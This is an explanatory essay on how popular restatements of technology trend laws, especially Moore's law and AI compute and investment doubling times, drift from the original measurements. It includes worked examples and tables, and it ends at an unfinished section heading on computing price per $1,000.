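# How Restated Technology Trend Laws Drift from Their Original Measurements

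## How a technology trend is measured and what a restatement can change

A trend law is a named statement that some measure of a technology grows or shrinks at a regular rate. Under Moore's law, for example, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) points out that it is an observation of a long-term trend, not a law of nature, and the same is true of other trend laws. Somebody collected figures on chips, disks or AI models, fitted a line to them and published the rate. Other people then quoted the rate, usually in one short sentence, and the popular version often differs from the original measurement. The error this difference can cause in a projection can be calculated.

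### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The doubling time is how long it takes to double. If a quantity starts at a and doubles every T months, then after t months it has reached

y = a·2^(t/T)

The exponent t/T is the number of doublings so far. If a quantity starts at 100 and has a doubling time of 18 months, it reaches 200 after 18 months and 400 after 36.

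Setting t to 12 gives the growth over one year, a factor of 2^(12/T). A doubling time of 12 months means a factor of 2 a year, 18 months a factor of 1.59, and 24 months a factor of 1.41. The doubling time in months for a yearly growth factor g is 12·ln 2 divided by ln g, where ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, shows the same trend in several notations on its *Trends in AI* dashboard. The computation spent on training frontier language models has grown 5× per year since 2020, which is a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. Percentages are the easiest form to misread, because they leave out the starting amount. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) converts a doubling time of 7 months into growth of over 200% a year, which means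 more than tripling.

Small changes in the doubling time T matter because T is in the exponent. Over ten years, doubling every 12 months multiplies a quantity by 1,024, doubling every 18 months by about 100, and doubling every 24 months by 32. Over twenty years, doubling every 12 months multiplies it by about a million, and doubling every 24 months by 1,024.

People are bad at judging exponential growth. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, asked students at Swiss universities to estimate, without a calculator, how many cases an imaginary epidemic would reach in thirty days if it started at 974. The correct answer was about a million. The median estimate was 15,000 among students told that cases grew by 26% a day, and 256,000 among those told the equivalent doubling time of three days. A doubling time is therefore the better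 way to state a trend, but 67% of the students given one still guessed too low. A reader who sees a doubling time of 18 months where the measurement was 24 will probably not realize how much the trend has changed.

Nobody observes a doubling time directly. Analysts get it from a straight line. Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula gives

ln y = ln a + (ln 2 / T)·t

which is a straight line in t with slope ln 2 / T. (Hence the convention of drawing such trends on a logarithmic axis, where a constant growth rate looks straight.) The analyst takes the logarithm of every data point and finds the best-fitting line, usually by least squares, which makes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between points and line as small as possible. Dividing ln 2 by the slope gives T.

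Uncertainty in the slope makes T uncertain too. O'Neill and colleagues calculated an interval for T by applying the same division to both ends of the slope's 95% confidence interval. Because the slope is in the denominator, the interval for T is lopsided. By their fit, private investment in AI robotics doubled every 9.5 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 21.9 months. Least squares will also give a doubling time for almost any rising series, whether or not its growth was exponential.

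### The five parts of a trend statement

A doubling time fully specifies a trend only when stated with the metric, the measurement window, the baseline and the selection rule.

The metric is the quantity measured, with its unit. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a headline rate for electrical power capacity of a doubling every ten months since mid-2024. Both trends concern record-holding sites over about the same two years, and the rates can differ because newer chips do more computing per watt. Either trend could easily be restated as "the largest AI data centre doubles every so many months", which omits the metric. Computing capacity can also be measured in more than one way. An item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents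 grew 4.6-fold in a year when ordinary compute capacity, counted in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold.

The measurement window is the span of dates that the data cover, and the measured growth rate can depend on it. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added by each quarter's AI chip sales grew roughly 6× in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× per year from 2024 on. The doubling time rose from under five months to nine. Short windows also make estimates less precise. Epoch AI's 2024 update on training compute put growth for notable AI models at 4.1× per year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. The estimate for the period since February 2022 was similar, at 4.4×, but its interval ran from 1.5 to 11.8, which corresponds to doubling times between about three and twenty months. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) tested forecasts on the records of many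 technologies and found that errors consistently shrank as the window behind the forecast lengthened.

The baseline is the starting value or comparison trend that growth is measured against. Changing it changes the stated growth, even when the projection stays the same. For example, O'Neill and colleagues extrapolate one curve to 2030 and arrive at AI roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and 200 times more capable than GPT-5, its 2025 model.

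The selection rule decides which chips, drives or models count as data points. For its data-centre trend, Epoch AI kept only the largest site at each moment, which left ten past observations from a much larger dataset. With so few points, the rate is uncertain. When Epoch reran the analysis 1,000 times with random errors added to its capacity estimates and dates, nine in ten results fell between 2.3× and 5.1× per year, or doubling times of roughly ten and five months. Epoch also estimates that the training compute of notable models grows 4.1× per year, doubling every 5.9 months. O'Neill and colleagues used Epoch's data for nearly the same years but kept only frontier models, the leading ones of their day, with confident estimates, and found a doubling time of 5.3 months. The data had changed a little in between, so the different selection rule may not explain the whole gap. Over ten years,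 the difference between the two rates compounds to about a factor of five.

### The same machines, several doubling times

To illustrate these effects, suppose a laboratory records the speeds, in billions of operations per second, of the fastest and the cheapest computers on sale in each of six years.

| Year | Fastest | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2 | 1 |
| 2011 | 4 | 1 |
| 2012 | 8 | 1 |
| 2013 | 16 | 2 |
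| 2015 | 32 | 2 |
| 2017 | 64 | 4 |

The speed of the fastest machines doubles every 12 months from 2010 to 2013 and every 24 months from 2013 to 2017. A least-squares line through all six points gives a doubling time of 17 months, which matches neither period. Over the ten years after 2017, speed would grow by a factor of 1,024 if it doubled every 12 months, 32 if it doubled every 24 months, and about 130 if it doubled every 17 months.

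Changing which machines are included also changes the doubling time, even over the whole window. The speed of the cheapest machines doubles every 41 months, while a fit to all twelve machines gives 24 months. A fit to the fastest machines after 2013 also gives 24 months, but the two fits share only three data points, so two people who agree on "24 months" may be describing quite different trends. The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. The fastest machine of 2017 is 32 times as fast as the fastest of 2010 and 64 times as fast as the cheapest of that year.

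None of these answers is a mistake. Each is correct for its own window and rule, and wrong once it is attached to another.

### A published table with most of the parts

O'Neill and colleagues set a good example of how to report such figures. They argue that the growth-oriented economy makes advanced AI more dangerous, and their first chart compares the doubling times of twelve AI metrics with Moore's law. The supplement gives the numbers behind the chart. The rows on frontier models and Nvidia's chips use data from Epoch AI, the row on task difficulty uses data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the others use data from Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*.

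| Metric | Doubling time in months (95% interval) | Data points | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model scoring above 60% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test (halving time) | 3.3 (2.5–5.1) | 5 | Apr 2022–Apr 2024 |
| Training compute of frontier models | 5.3 (5.1–5.5) | 47 | Sep 2010–Aug 2024 |
| Task difficulty completed by AI, 80% success | 6.8 (6.0–7.8) | 32 | Feb 2019–Nov 2025 |
| Parameter size of frontier models | 8.9 (7.2–11.6) | 40 | Sep 2010–Jul 2024 |
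| Private investment in AI robotics | 9.5 (6.1–21.9) | 7 | 2018–2024 |
| Installed Nvidia computing power | 9.8 (9.5–10.1) | 24 | Jan 2019–Oct 2024 |
| Private investment in generative AI | 11.3 (7.9–20.1) | 6 | 2019–2024 |
| New generative AI companies | 22.0 (17.5–29.7) | 6 | 2019–2024 |
| Energy efficiency of leading AI hardware | 22.7 (18.6–29.2) | 12 | Apr 2016–Jun 2024 |
| Private investment in AI | 27.1 (23.0–32.9) | 12 | 2013–2024 |
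| AI patents granted | 30.4 (26.7–35.3) | 14 | 2010–2023 |
| New industrial robots in China | 37.0 (31.7–44.4) | 13 | 2011–2023 |

The shortest doubling time, 3.3 months for small models, is based on five data points over two years. Nine of the twelve metrics have doubling times under 24 months, but for two of them the interval extends past 24 months, so only seven are clearly faster than Moore's law.

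The table omits starting values, so projecting a level requires going back to the underlying data. The accompanying text gives the selection rules, including how the metrics were chosen. O'Neill and colleagues began with 298 fitted series. They kept 158 in which, among other conditions, the line accounted for at least half of the variation in the logarithms and the interval was not too wide, then chose twelve of those as representative. Because these rules excluded series that grew irregularly, the chart is fair evidence that several AI metrics have outpaced Moore's law, but much weaker evidence about AI metrics in general.

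The main text restates even this careful record less precisely. The task-difficulty row is based on how long human professionals take to do tasks that AI models complete with 80% probability. The main text describes this first as a trend of "AI capabilities doubling every 7 months", and then as AI systems becoming over three times more capable each year. Rounding 6.8 months to 7 does little harm. It lowers the projected growth over six years from about 1,540-fold to about 1,250-fold, and the interval already runs from 600-fold to 4,100-fold. The change of metric is more serious, because a model that can finish tasks three times as long is not three times as capable in any defined unit. O'Neill and colleagues do add that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks.

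### Revision, restatement and drift

Published numbers change for good reasons too, and statistical offices have established procedures for revising them. The UK government's *Statement on Revision Policy* (2019) defines a revision as any change to official statistics after publication, and commits the government to announcing scheduled revisions beforehand. *Glossary:Revision*, from the European Union's statistical office, Eurostat, lists the usual causes, which include better estimation techniques, more data, and changes in definitions or in the base year. These causes correspond closely to the parts of a trend statement. Eurostat also warns users when a major revision is likely to alter a series considerably.

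A revision of a trend law is an announced change, made by the original authors or resulting from a new measurement. For example, Epoch AI's 2024 update reported the new rate of 4.1× alongside the roughly 4× that the group had published in 2022, gave the new window, and explained that the database now held three times as many compute estimates. A restatement is a later repetition of a trend without any new measurement, and it can be perfectly accurate. Drift is an unannounced change in the metric, doubling time, measurement window, baseline or selection rule between the measurement and its restatement.

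In 2013 the invented laboratory publishes a doubling time of 12 months for the speed of the fastest machines on sale since 2010. In 2017 it adds newer machines and publishes a revised figure of 17 months, explaining the change. The same year, a journalist who has read only the first paper writes that computers double in speed every year. The journalist has copied the number exactly, but the sentence has drifted from the original measurement because it replaces "the fastest machines" with "computers" and applies a rate for 2010 to 2013 to the present.

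Converting a doubling time of 5.2 months into growth of 5× per year is not drift, because the two are equivalent. An extrapolation is also not drift if the writer gives the measured window and openly assumes that the rate will hold beyond it. Omitting the window is harder to classify, because the writer has not strictly altered it, but readers will take the rate to be current. The sensible test is whether the shortened sentence would still be true of the original data. Intent doesn't matter, and most drift is probably innocent.

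Misquotation is fairly common in other fields. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) reviews 46 studies that checked about 32,000 quotations and references, and counts a reference as an error if it does not support the claim attached to it. A drifted trend law can be harder to catch than these errors, because someone who looks up the cited paper may well find the same number there.

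## Moore's law: from components on the cheapest chip to computing power every 18 months

The popular form of Moore's law is that computing power doubles every 18 months. People usually trace it to Gordon Moore's 1965 article, which used a different metric, doubling time and selection rule. Moore changed some of these himself, and colleagues, journalists and his company changed the rest.

### What Moore measured in 1965

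Moore, a chemist, ran research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early Californian chipmaker, when the trade magazine *Electronics* asked him to forecast the next ten years of the components industry. Integrated circuits, which put several transistors and other parts on one piece of silicon, still cost more than the same circuits built from separate parts, and the military was their main buyer. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) argued that integrated circuits would become the cheaper way to make electronics.

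Moore's argument concerns the cost per component. A simple chip needs nearly the same silicon and package however few components it has, so adding components at first makes each one cheaper. Beyond some point, the extra components make so many chips defective that the cost per working component rises again. The number of components that gives the lowest cost per component grows as manufacturing improves. That number was about 10 in 1962 and about 50 in 1965. Moore wrote that this "complexity for minimum component costs" had risen by roughly a factor of two per year, and saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years. At that rate, the chip with the lowest cost per component would have 65,000 components by 1975.

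Moore had five data points, and his graph did not name the devices. EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* reports that David Laws, a curator at the Computer History Museum, identified them from an old photograph and a torn sheet of Moore's notepaper. All five came from Fairchild.

| Year | Device | Components | Yearly doubling from 1 in 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Single transistor | 1 | 1 |
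| 1962 | Logic gate | 7 | 8 |
| 1963 | Half-shift register (Laws's best candidate) | 18 | 16 |
| 1964 | Flip-flop | 34 | 32 |
| 1965 | Decade counter | 58 | 64 |

A least-squares line through these counts gives a doubling time of 12.0 months, or 11.9 months without the lone transistor, which is not an integrated circuit. So the yearly rate was a fair reading of the data, but the data covered only six years and one company. Moore (2006) later recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* that Fairchild had not yet put the last device on sale.

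The figures in the article do not quite agree with each other. Moore expected about 1,000 components in 1970, but Microprocessor Report (2004), a trade newsletter, pointed out that 50 components doubling yearly from 1965 make 1,600 in 1970 and 51,200 in 1975. Moore's figure for 1975 is 2 to the 16th power, or 65,536, the result of sixteen yearly doublings from one component in 1959. The same line gives 2,048 for 1970, so the gap in that year is wider than the newsletter calculated.

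Moore took the 1,000 from a separate plot of costs. Growth from 50 to 1,000 components in five years means doubling every 14 months. The two cost minima, 10 and 50, are three years apart and imply doubling about every 15.5 months, which would have led to roughly 11,000 components in 1975. Two values from a hand-drawn curve are weak evidence, but Moore's cost curves suggest a slower rate than the famous yearly doubling, which he based on a handful of actual devices that he took to be minimum-cost chips.

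### The 1975 revision

Ten years later Moore was at Intel, which he had co-founded in 1968, and Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, was giving the trend its name. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) reported that complexity had kept doubling about every year. Between 1959 and 1975 the area of the largest chips grew about 20-fold, and finer lines and spacings packed components about 32 times more densely. Together these account for a 640-fold increase, but doubling every year required about 65,000-fold. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to circuit and device cleverness, meaning better layouts that left less of the chip idle.

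Moore expected better packing to yield at most another factor of four, because the most densely packed design he knew of had almost no idle area left. This was the charge-coupled device (CCD), a kind of memory chip that passes electric charge along a row of closely spaced cells and needs no contacts inside the array. With only larger chips and finer lines to rely on, he suggested that the doubling time might lengthen to two years by the end of the decade.

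The "two years" figure is rounded. A 20-fold gain is 4.3 doublings and a 32-fold gain is 5, so without cleverness the industry would have achieved 9.3 doublings in sixteen years, or one every 20.6 months. Moore later explained that he had rounded the contribution of cleverness up to half of the total "for simplicity's sake". Over ten years, doubling every 20.6 months gives 57-fold growth, while doubling every 24 months gives 32-fold growth.

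Moore also misjudged the timing. "I knew too much," he wrote in the 2006 memoir. He knew Intel had larger CCD memories on the way, so he expected yearly doubling to continue for another five years before slowing. But stray radiation from the packaging could erase bits in these chips, and Intel dropped them after the first product. The slowdown began at once. From 1980 on, the 1975 projection would have given the right growth rate but component counts nearly six times too high.

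Moore's change of the doubling period from one year to two was a revision, as the term is used here, because he announced it, gave the reason and showed how he arrived at the new figure.

### From the cheapest chip to the most complex one

A second change came in the same paper without any announcement. In 1965 the metric was the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component. In 1975 Moore plotted component counts for "complex integrated circuits", and he measured chip area on the most complex devices commercially available. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the most thorough critique of the law's history, observes that this implicitly changed its meaning. (Tuomi, a technology researcher, was then at the European Commission.)

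Four years later, Moore (1979) made the new selection rule explicit in a conference talk, *Are We Really Ready for VLSI²?* He called the curve an envelope drawn through a few of the most complex types on sale, and said that most circuits fell well below it. He also plotted Intel's products of 1977 and 1978. Few came near what he now called the "Moore's Law" limit, and by Tuomi's reading most fell short of it by one to three orders of magnitude. The graph had no points between 1965 and 1968 because none of the chips made in those years came close to the limit. The industry could not think of products that were both that complex and useful to enough customers.

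A curve through record holders leaves out the years when nobody set a record, so it looks smoother than the industry's progress was. Projections from it also don't apply to ordinary chips. The difference between the most complex chip and the cheapest per component was probably small in 1965, when the few chips in existence were simple and Fairchild's newest was also close to its cheapest per component. By the late 1970s the difference was very large, and Moore seems to have forgotten that the measure had changed. In a later account, included in *Moore on Moore*, a collection of his remarks by the history newsletter The Chip Letter, he describes the 1965 forecast as one about the most complex circuits commercially available.

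Tuomi also disputes the data point Moore used to show that his 1965 forecast had come true. The chip for 1975 was a CCD memory of 16,384 bits. The graph shows it with about 32,000 components, but Moore's breakdown into three factors treats it as having about 64,000. Tuomi calls this a "logical hat-trick" because no such chip existed. Intel's first 64-kilobit memory came out in 1979. The CCD was also not a typical product or the cheapest per component. Intel sold it for a few months and then stopped production.

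The objection is sound, but it does less damage than Tuomi's tone implies. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (2015) also puts the chip at some 32,000 components and treats this as a near miss, off by a factor of two after a forecast of thousandfold growth. If there were 15 doublings in 16 years rather than 16, the doubling time would be 12.8 months instead of 12. The 1975 revision does not depend on the disputed count, because Moore derived it from chip area and line widths, which Tuomi does not dispute. The objection does refute the claim that the 1965 forecast came true as written. That forecast was about the cheapest chip, and nobody checked it in 1975.

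### How 18 months entered the law

Neither Moore's 1965 projection nor his 1975 revision gave a doubling time of 18 months. In *No Exponential is Forever*, a 2003 talk to chip designers, Moore traced the number to an Intel colleague, Dave House. "I never said 18 months," he told the audience. "I said one year and two years." House had reasoned that because the number of transistors was doubling every two years and each transistor was also getting faster, computer performance would double about every 18 months.

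This reasoning is respectable as a rough estimate. If performance grows in proportion to the number of transistors times their speed, the rates add:

1/18 = 1/24 + 1/72

House's figure therefore requires transistor speed to double only every 72 months. Tuomi argues that 18 months could not have come from this combination, because people were already quoting it in the 1980s, when clock speeds were rising slowly. But in Tuomi's own data, desktop processors became about four times faster in the decade after 1976, doubling every 60 months. Combined with a two-year doubling in the number of transistors, that rate doubles computing power every 17 months.

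The weak step is the assumption that twice the transistors means twice the performance. For Intel processors, Tuomi found that instructions executed per second grew about tenfold in the first ten years, doubling roughly every three years, more slowly than the transistor count. Instructions per second is also a flawed measure, because it counts an instruction that handles 32 bits the same as one that handles four. Moore's 2003 graph of Intel processor performance since 1971 showed a doubling about every 20 months, close enough for him to concede that House had been nearly right.

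*Microprocessor Report* gives a less flattering origin for the 18-month figure, saying that people who could not make 12 or 24 months fit the data chose the midpoint. That may explain why the figure spread, but Moore's own account is better evidence of where it began. Tuomi qualifies Moore's denial in a footnote, noting that Moore said in a 1997 speech that processor performance would double every 18 to 24 months. Moore never gave 18 months as the doubling time for the number of components.

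House had changed both the metric and the rate. The law drifted when people attached his rate to Moore's metric and dated the result to 1965. In spring 2002, Intel itself stated on its *Moore's Law* web page that Moore's original paper had predicted a doubling of transistors per integrated circuit every 18 months through 1975. At that rate, Moore's 50 components in 1965 would have grown to about 5,100 by 1975, but he forecast 65,000.

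The same page had a table of Intel's processors. The first was the 4004 of 1971, with 2,250 transistors, and the last, according to Tuomi, was the Pentium 4 of 2000, with 42 million. Between those two chips, the transistor count doubled every 24.5 months on average.

Intel's *Moore's Law* (1997) page states that Moore predicted in 1965 that the density of transistors on microprocessors would double every two years. This replaced the number of components with their density, attributed the 1975 rate to 1965, and applied the prediction to microprocessors, which Intel first sold in 1971. Tuomi notes that Intel removed the doubling time after April 2002. Its later *Moores Law* page credits Moore only with observing exponential growth and predicting that it would continue, which is vague but true.

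The company Moore co-founded misstated the law, and so did others. The 2001 edition of the semiconductor industry's technology roadmap defined the law as a doubling every 18 months but used three years for its own near-term forecasts of microprocessors. Over a decade, the first rate gives about hundredfold growth and the second about tenfold. *Extending Moore's Law*, a US government web page, credited Moore's 1965 article with the prediction that processing power, "or the number of transistors on a chip", would double every 18 months, treating the two as the same quantity. The page also recommended Moore's 2003 paper, the subject of a talk in which he had disowned the 18-month figure. eWeek's *Gordon Moore Reflects on Chips, Cubicles and Fishing*, a report of an appearance by Moore, gave the same rate for processing power and also dated it to 1965.

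In January 2000, Joel Birnbaum and R. Stanley Williams published an article in *Physics Today* with a graph of Intel processors from the 4004 to the late Pentiums. Brenner (2001) pointed out in a letter to the magazine, *More on Moore's Law*, that the line on the graph doubles about every 26 months, while the caption gives a factor of four every three years, or a doubling every 18 months. Over 27 years, roughly the span of the graph, the two rates differ by a factor of nearly fifty.

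But Brenner then added that the doubling time really had been 18 months for a decade or so from the mid-1970s. The letter gives no chip counts for the start of that period, and the growth it reports for Intel's processors between 1980 and 1990, from 29,000 transistors to about 1.2 million, implies a doubling time of 22 months. There is still a little truth in the claim. Intel's table shows a doubling time of 19 months between the 8080 processor of 1974 and the 8086 of 1978, and according to *IEEE Spectrum*, memory chips kept doubling about every 18 months for longer because their repeated cells are simpler to design. But memory chips and one pair of processors are too narrow a basis for a general law.

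### Three extensions and what they add

The quantity said to double changed along with the doubling period. Tuomi distinguishes three extensions of the law, all with a period of 18 months, and cites a prominent user of each. Bill Gates applied the law to the processing power of a chip, Al Gore to computing power, and the economist Robert Gordon to the price of computing power, which was supposed to halve.

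Processing power depends on how much useful work a chip completes in a second, which is affected by the chip's design and the programs it runs as well as its number of components. Intel's 8088 processor, used in early personal computers, took an average of 12 clock ticks to execute one instruction, while chips of about 2000 could complete three or more instructions per tick, an improvement that neither transistor counts nor clock speeds measure.

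Restating the law in terms of computing power shifts the measurement from the chip to the whole machine, including its memory, disks, connections and software. Links between a processor and the rest of the computer are typically about ten times slower than links inside the chip, so a faster processor may spend its time waiting. Computing power is also harder to measure. An industry group published standard speed tests for computers in 1989 and had to replace them in 1992, partly because manufacturers had learned to tune their software to the tests. Moore once complained that many tasks took longer on his 196-megahertz Pentium with Windows 95 than they had on an older 60-megahertz machine.

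Restating Moore's law in terms of the price of computing turns a rate of technical progress into a claim about markets, and the analyst must decide how much of a computer's price reflects better quality. Tuomi's review found that quality-adjusted prices mostly fell more slowly than the 18-month version implies.

Tuomi adds that each extension could be true even though Moore never stated it. The second has since found some support. According to Our World in Data, the computing capacity of personal computers doubled every 1.5 years between 1975 and 2009, which matches the popular version of the law. Transistor counts did not double at that rate.

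Some writers restated the law in terms of density. The technology journalist Robert Cringely wrote in a 1992 book that the number of transistors per square inch doubled every 18 months. A density measure leaves out the growth in chip size, which accounted for more than a quarter of the doublings in Moore's 1975 breakdown. In the same breakdown, finer lines alone doubled density only about every three years.

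### Testing the versions against real chips

Few people who quoted the law had checked it against a list of chips, although doing so takes minutes. Tuomi projected from the 4004, which had 2,250 transistors in 1971, to the Pentium 4 in 2000. *Microprocessor Report* projected from Moore's 50 components in 1965 to 2004. The first figure in the table below comes from applying Tuomi's method to the original yearly rate.

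| Doubling time | Projected for 2000 from 1971 | Projected for 2004 from 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 trillion | 27.4 trillion |
| 18 months | 1.5 billion | 3.3 billion |
| 24 months | 52 million | 37 million |
| Actual chips | 42 million (Pentium 4) | 125 million (Pentium 4), 592 million (Itanium 2) |

The 18-month version overshoots the Pentium 4 of 2000 by about 1.4 billion transistors, an error of some 3,400%, which puts the industry almost eight years behind that projection. The two-year version overshoots by about 10 million transistors, or seven months. In the right-hand column, the same two-year rate gives counts that are too low, by a factor of three for a desktop processor and sixteen for Intel's largest server chip. This is because the projection starts in 1965 and applies the slower rate to ten years in which component counts were still growing faster.

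Tuomi then tested whether growth had been regular. He plotted every Intel microprocessor, including the cheaper variants that most graphs omit, and fitted separate trends to three parts of the data. The doubling time was about 22 months in the first decade, 33 months after the introduction of the 80386 in the mid-1980s, and 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. Over ten years, doubling every 22 months would produce 44-fold growth, while doubling every 54 months would produce less than fivefold growth.

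His selection rule and window help to explain that last figure. Intel released 18 versions of the Pentium II, and a family of near-identical chips spread over several years presumably flattens a trend line. The window also closed just before a jump. Between the Pentium II of 1997, with about 7.5 million transistors, and the Pentium 4 of 2000, the count doubled roughly every 15 months. Most of the new transistors were cache, fast memory that had previously sat on separate chips. In 1998, moving cache onto the processor took Intel's Celeron from 7.5 million transistors to 19 million within a couple of months. A count that includes cache measures real progress in manufacturing, but part of the jump came from moving memory from other chips onto the processor.

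The trend also depends on which year a chip is assigned to. Tuomi gives the example of the 16-kilobit memory chip. It was available in 1976, but shipments suggest that it reached its lowest cost around 1983. Under Moore's original metric, the chip belongs in 1983, but nearly all published graphs that explain their dating use the earlier year. At one doubling every two years, the seven-year difference amounts to three and a half doublings, or a factor of about eleven.

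### Was the law ever valid?

Tuomi concludes that Moore's law "never was valid". That is hard to dispute for the version in which transistor counts double every 18 months. Its prediction for 2000 was off by a factor of 35, according to data Intel had published on the same web page as the claim.

The verdict is too strong for the two-year version if the metric is the number of transistors on the largest chips of the day. The average doubling time was 24.5 months from the 4004 to the Pentium 4, and 22 months from the 4004 to the Itanium 2 of 2004. *Moore's Law@50* (Laws, 2015) mentions a then-recent chip from the graphics-processor maker Nvidia with over nine billion transistors, which gives an average of 24 months from the 4004. Each of these averages compares only two chips, of different kinds, which makes the law look somewhat more accurate than it is. Our World in Data plots many chips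 instead and finds that a line with a two-year doubling time fits the counts for over half a century.

The irregular stretches Tuomi found are compatible with this good long-run fit, because growth can speed up and slow down for years at a time and still average a doubling every two years over forty years. The two-year rate has been a good guide to transistor counts on the largest chips over decades but a poor one over five years, when the error can easily reach a factor of two or more. Tuomi also argued in 2002 that the law was becoming an increasingly misleading guide to future developments. That was wrong about transistor counts for at least the next thirteen years but more accurate about speed, because around 2006 smaller transistors stopped bringing the automatic gains in speed and power consumption that had sustained House's version.

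A different explanation for the fit is that the industry aimed for it. In Moore's 2006 account, chipmakers did not analyse their own pace at first. Once they noticed that a new generation of manufacturing technology arrived about every three years, they deliberately tried to keep up that pace, and an industry roadmap made it a formal goal. Companies then began to move every two years to get ahead of their competitors, which accelerated progress. Moore saw this as a strong example of how awareness of such trends had driven the industry. Laws quotes Craig Barrett, then Intel's chief executive, calling the law "a fundamental expectation that everybody at Intel buys into". In *IEEE Spectrum*, the lithography specialist Chris Mack describes it as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

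Tuomi argues that chips improved quickly because of unusual economic conditions, not because the law drove progress. In his view, the supply of technology ran ahead of demand for decades, and new software, the personal computer and then the internet arrived in time to absorb it. A graph of transistor counts cannot settle the disagreement, since both accounts predict the same rising line. Moore's evidence on timing favours the industry-target account, at least from the 1990s, because the interval between generations shortened after companies had noticed it, which is odd if the trend was only a by-product of demand. The weakness of that account is that the target was not the popular version of the law. Engineers worked to a schedule for the next generation of equipment, and the roadmap could include a definition of the law based on 18 months alongside a plan based on three years.

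If the industry did steer by the trend, the prediction's good fit is less impressive and gives less reason to expect the trend to continue, since companies can maintain it only as long as they can pay for it. The definition has also been conveniently flexible, as *Microprocessor Report* complained. The chips on the graph changed from simple logic circuits in 1965 to a CCD memory in 1975 and microprocessors with large caches by 2000, and each choice, though reasonable at the time, kept the line straight.

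### Recent counts and current wording

Doubling every two years still comes close to the transistor counts of the largest products. Starting from the 4004, it gives about 210 billion transistors in 2024, and Nvidia reports 208 billion for Blackwell, the AI processor it announced in March of that year. But Blackwell is two pieces of silicon joined in one package. Counting a single piece, as Moore did, gives 104 billion, which is two years behind the trend. Whether the law held in 2024 therefore depends on whether transistors are counted per piece or per package, which the popular wording doesn't specify.

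Cost, the subject of the 1965 article, has followed a separate trend. Mack estimated in 2015 that over the previous decade the cost of finished silicon per unit area had risen by about 10% a year, while transistor area had shrunk by about 25% a year. The cost per transistor was therefore still falling by about 17% a year, but Mack expected rising lithography costs to end that decline soon. Transistor counts can keep doubling after that, as long as customers will pay more for each chip.

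Chipmakers have disagreed in public about whether the law still holds. In September 2022, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared it dead, while Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, called it "alive and well". *The Chip Letter*, which presents both remarks, suggests that the dispute may come from imprecise use of the term.

Intel's own statement of the law has become much more accurate. Intel's *Press Kit* on the subject and its *Moore's Law* (2023) open with the same text, which defines the law as a doubling of the transistors on an integrated circuit every two years "with minimal rise in cost". The text correctly assigns yearly doubling to 1965 and doubling every two years to 1975. It no longer mentions 18 months, and it includes cost again, though in a different form from Moore's. He had forecast that between 1965 and 1970 the number of components would rise twentyfold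 while the cost of each fell to a tenth, so the chip with the lowest cost per component would itself have doubled in cost. The definition still does not specify whether it means the integrated circuit that is cheapest per component or the largest on sale.

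## Computing power per dollar: Moore's law restated as a price trend

The last of Tuomi's three extensions of Moore's law turns it into a claim about the price of computing, whereas Moore plotted the cost per component in 1965. A transistor count doesn't directly measure the price of computing, because chips differ in how many of their transistors do arithmetic and how many store data, and because the price includes the seller's margin.

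### What has to stay fixed

To measure the price of computation, an analyst has to fix the workload, the number format, the kind of price and the treatment of inflation. Most published trends use peak speed instead of a workload. Peak speed is the maximum number of operations per second on the maker's data sheet, and real programs rarely reach it, partly because they wait for data. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 of Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. Their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic grew by 62% a year, but the speed at which they exchange data with their main memory grew by only 23%.

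Prices are also hard to establish. Nvidia usually announces no retail price for its best data-centre chips, and large customers negotiate, so Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave a third of the GPUs out of their price analysis. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* puts the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2022, at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. It values Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which excludes a margin like the one Nvidia's customers pay. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but an outside buyer would probably see a smaller gap. Inflation matters less over short periods. Epoch estimates that performance per dollar grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 in constant dollars and 45% in current dollars, equivalent to doubling times of 21 and 22 months.

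The number format is the easiest of these to overlook. Storing a number in fewer bits makes it less precise, but calculating with it takes less energy. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), by Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, lists the energy needed for one multiplication on an older manufacturing process: 3.7 picojoules for 32-bit floating-point numbers, 1.1 for 16-bit ones and 0.2 for 8-bit integers. Neural networks work well with less precise numbers, so chipmakers have added hardware for shorter and shorter formats. Each multiplication still counts as one operation, so a chip can gain operations per second without getting any faster at work that needs longer formats.

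### The chart of calculations per second per $1,000

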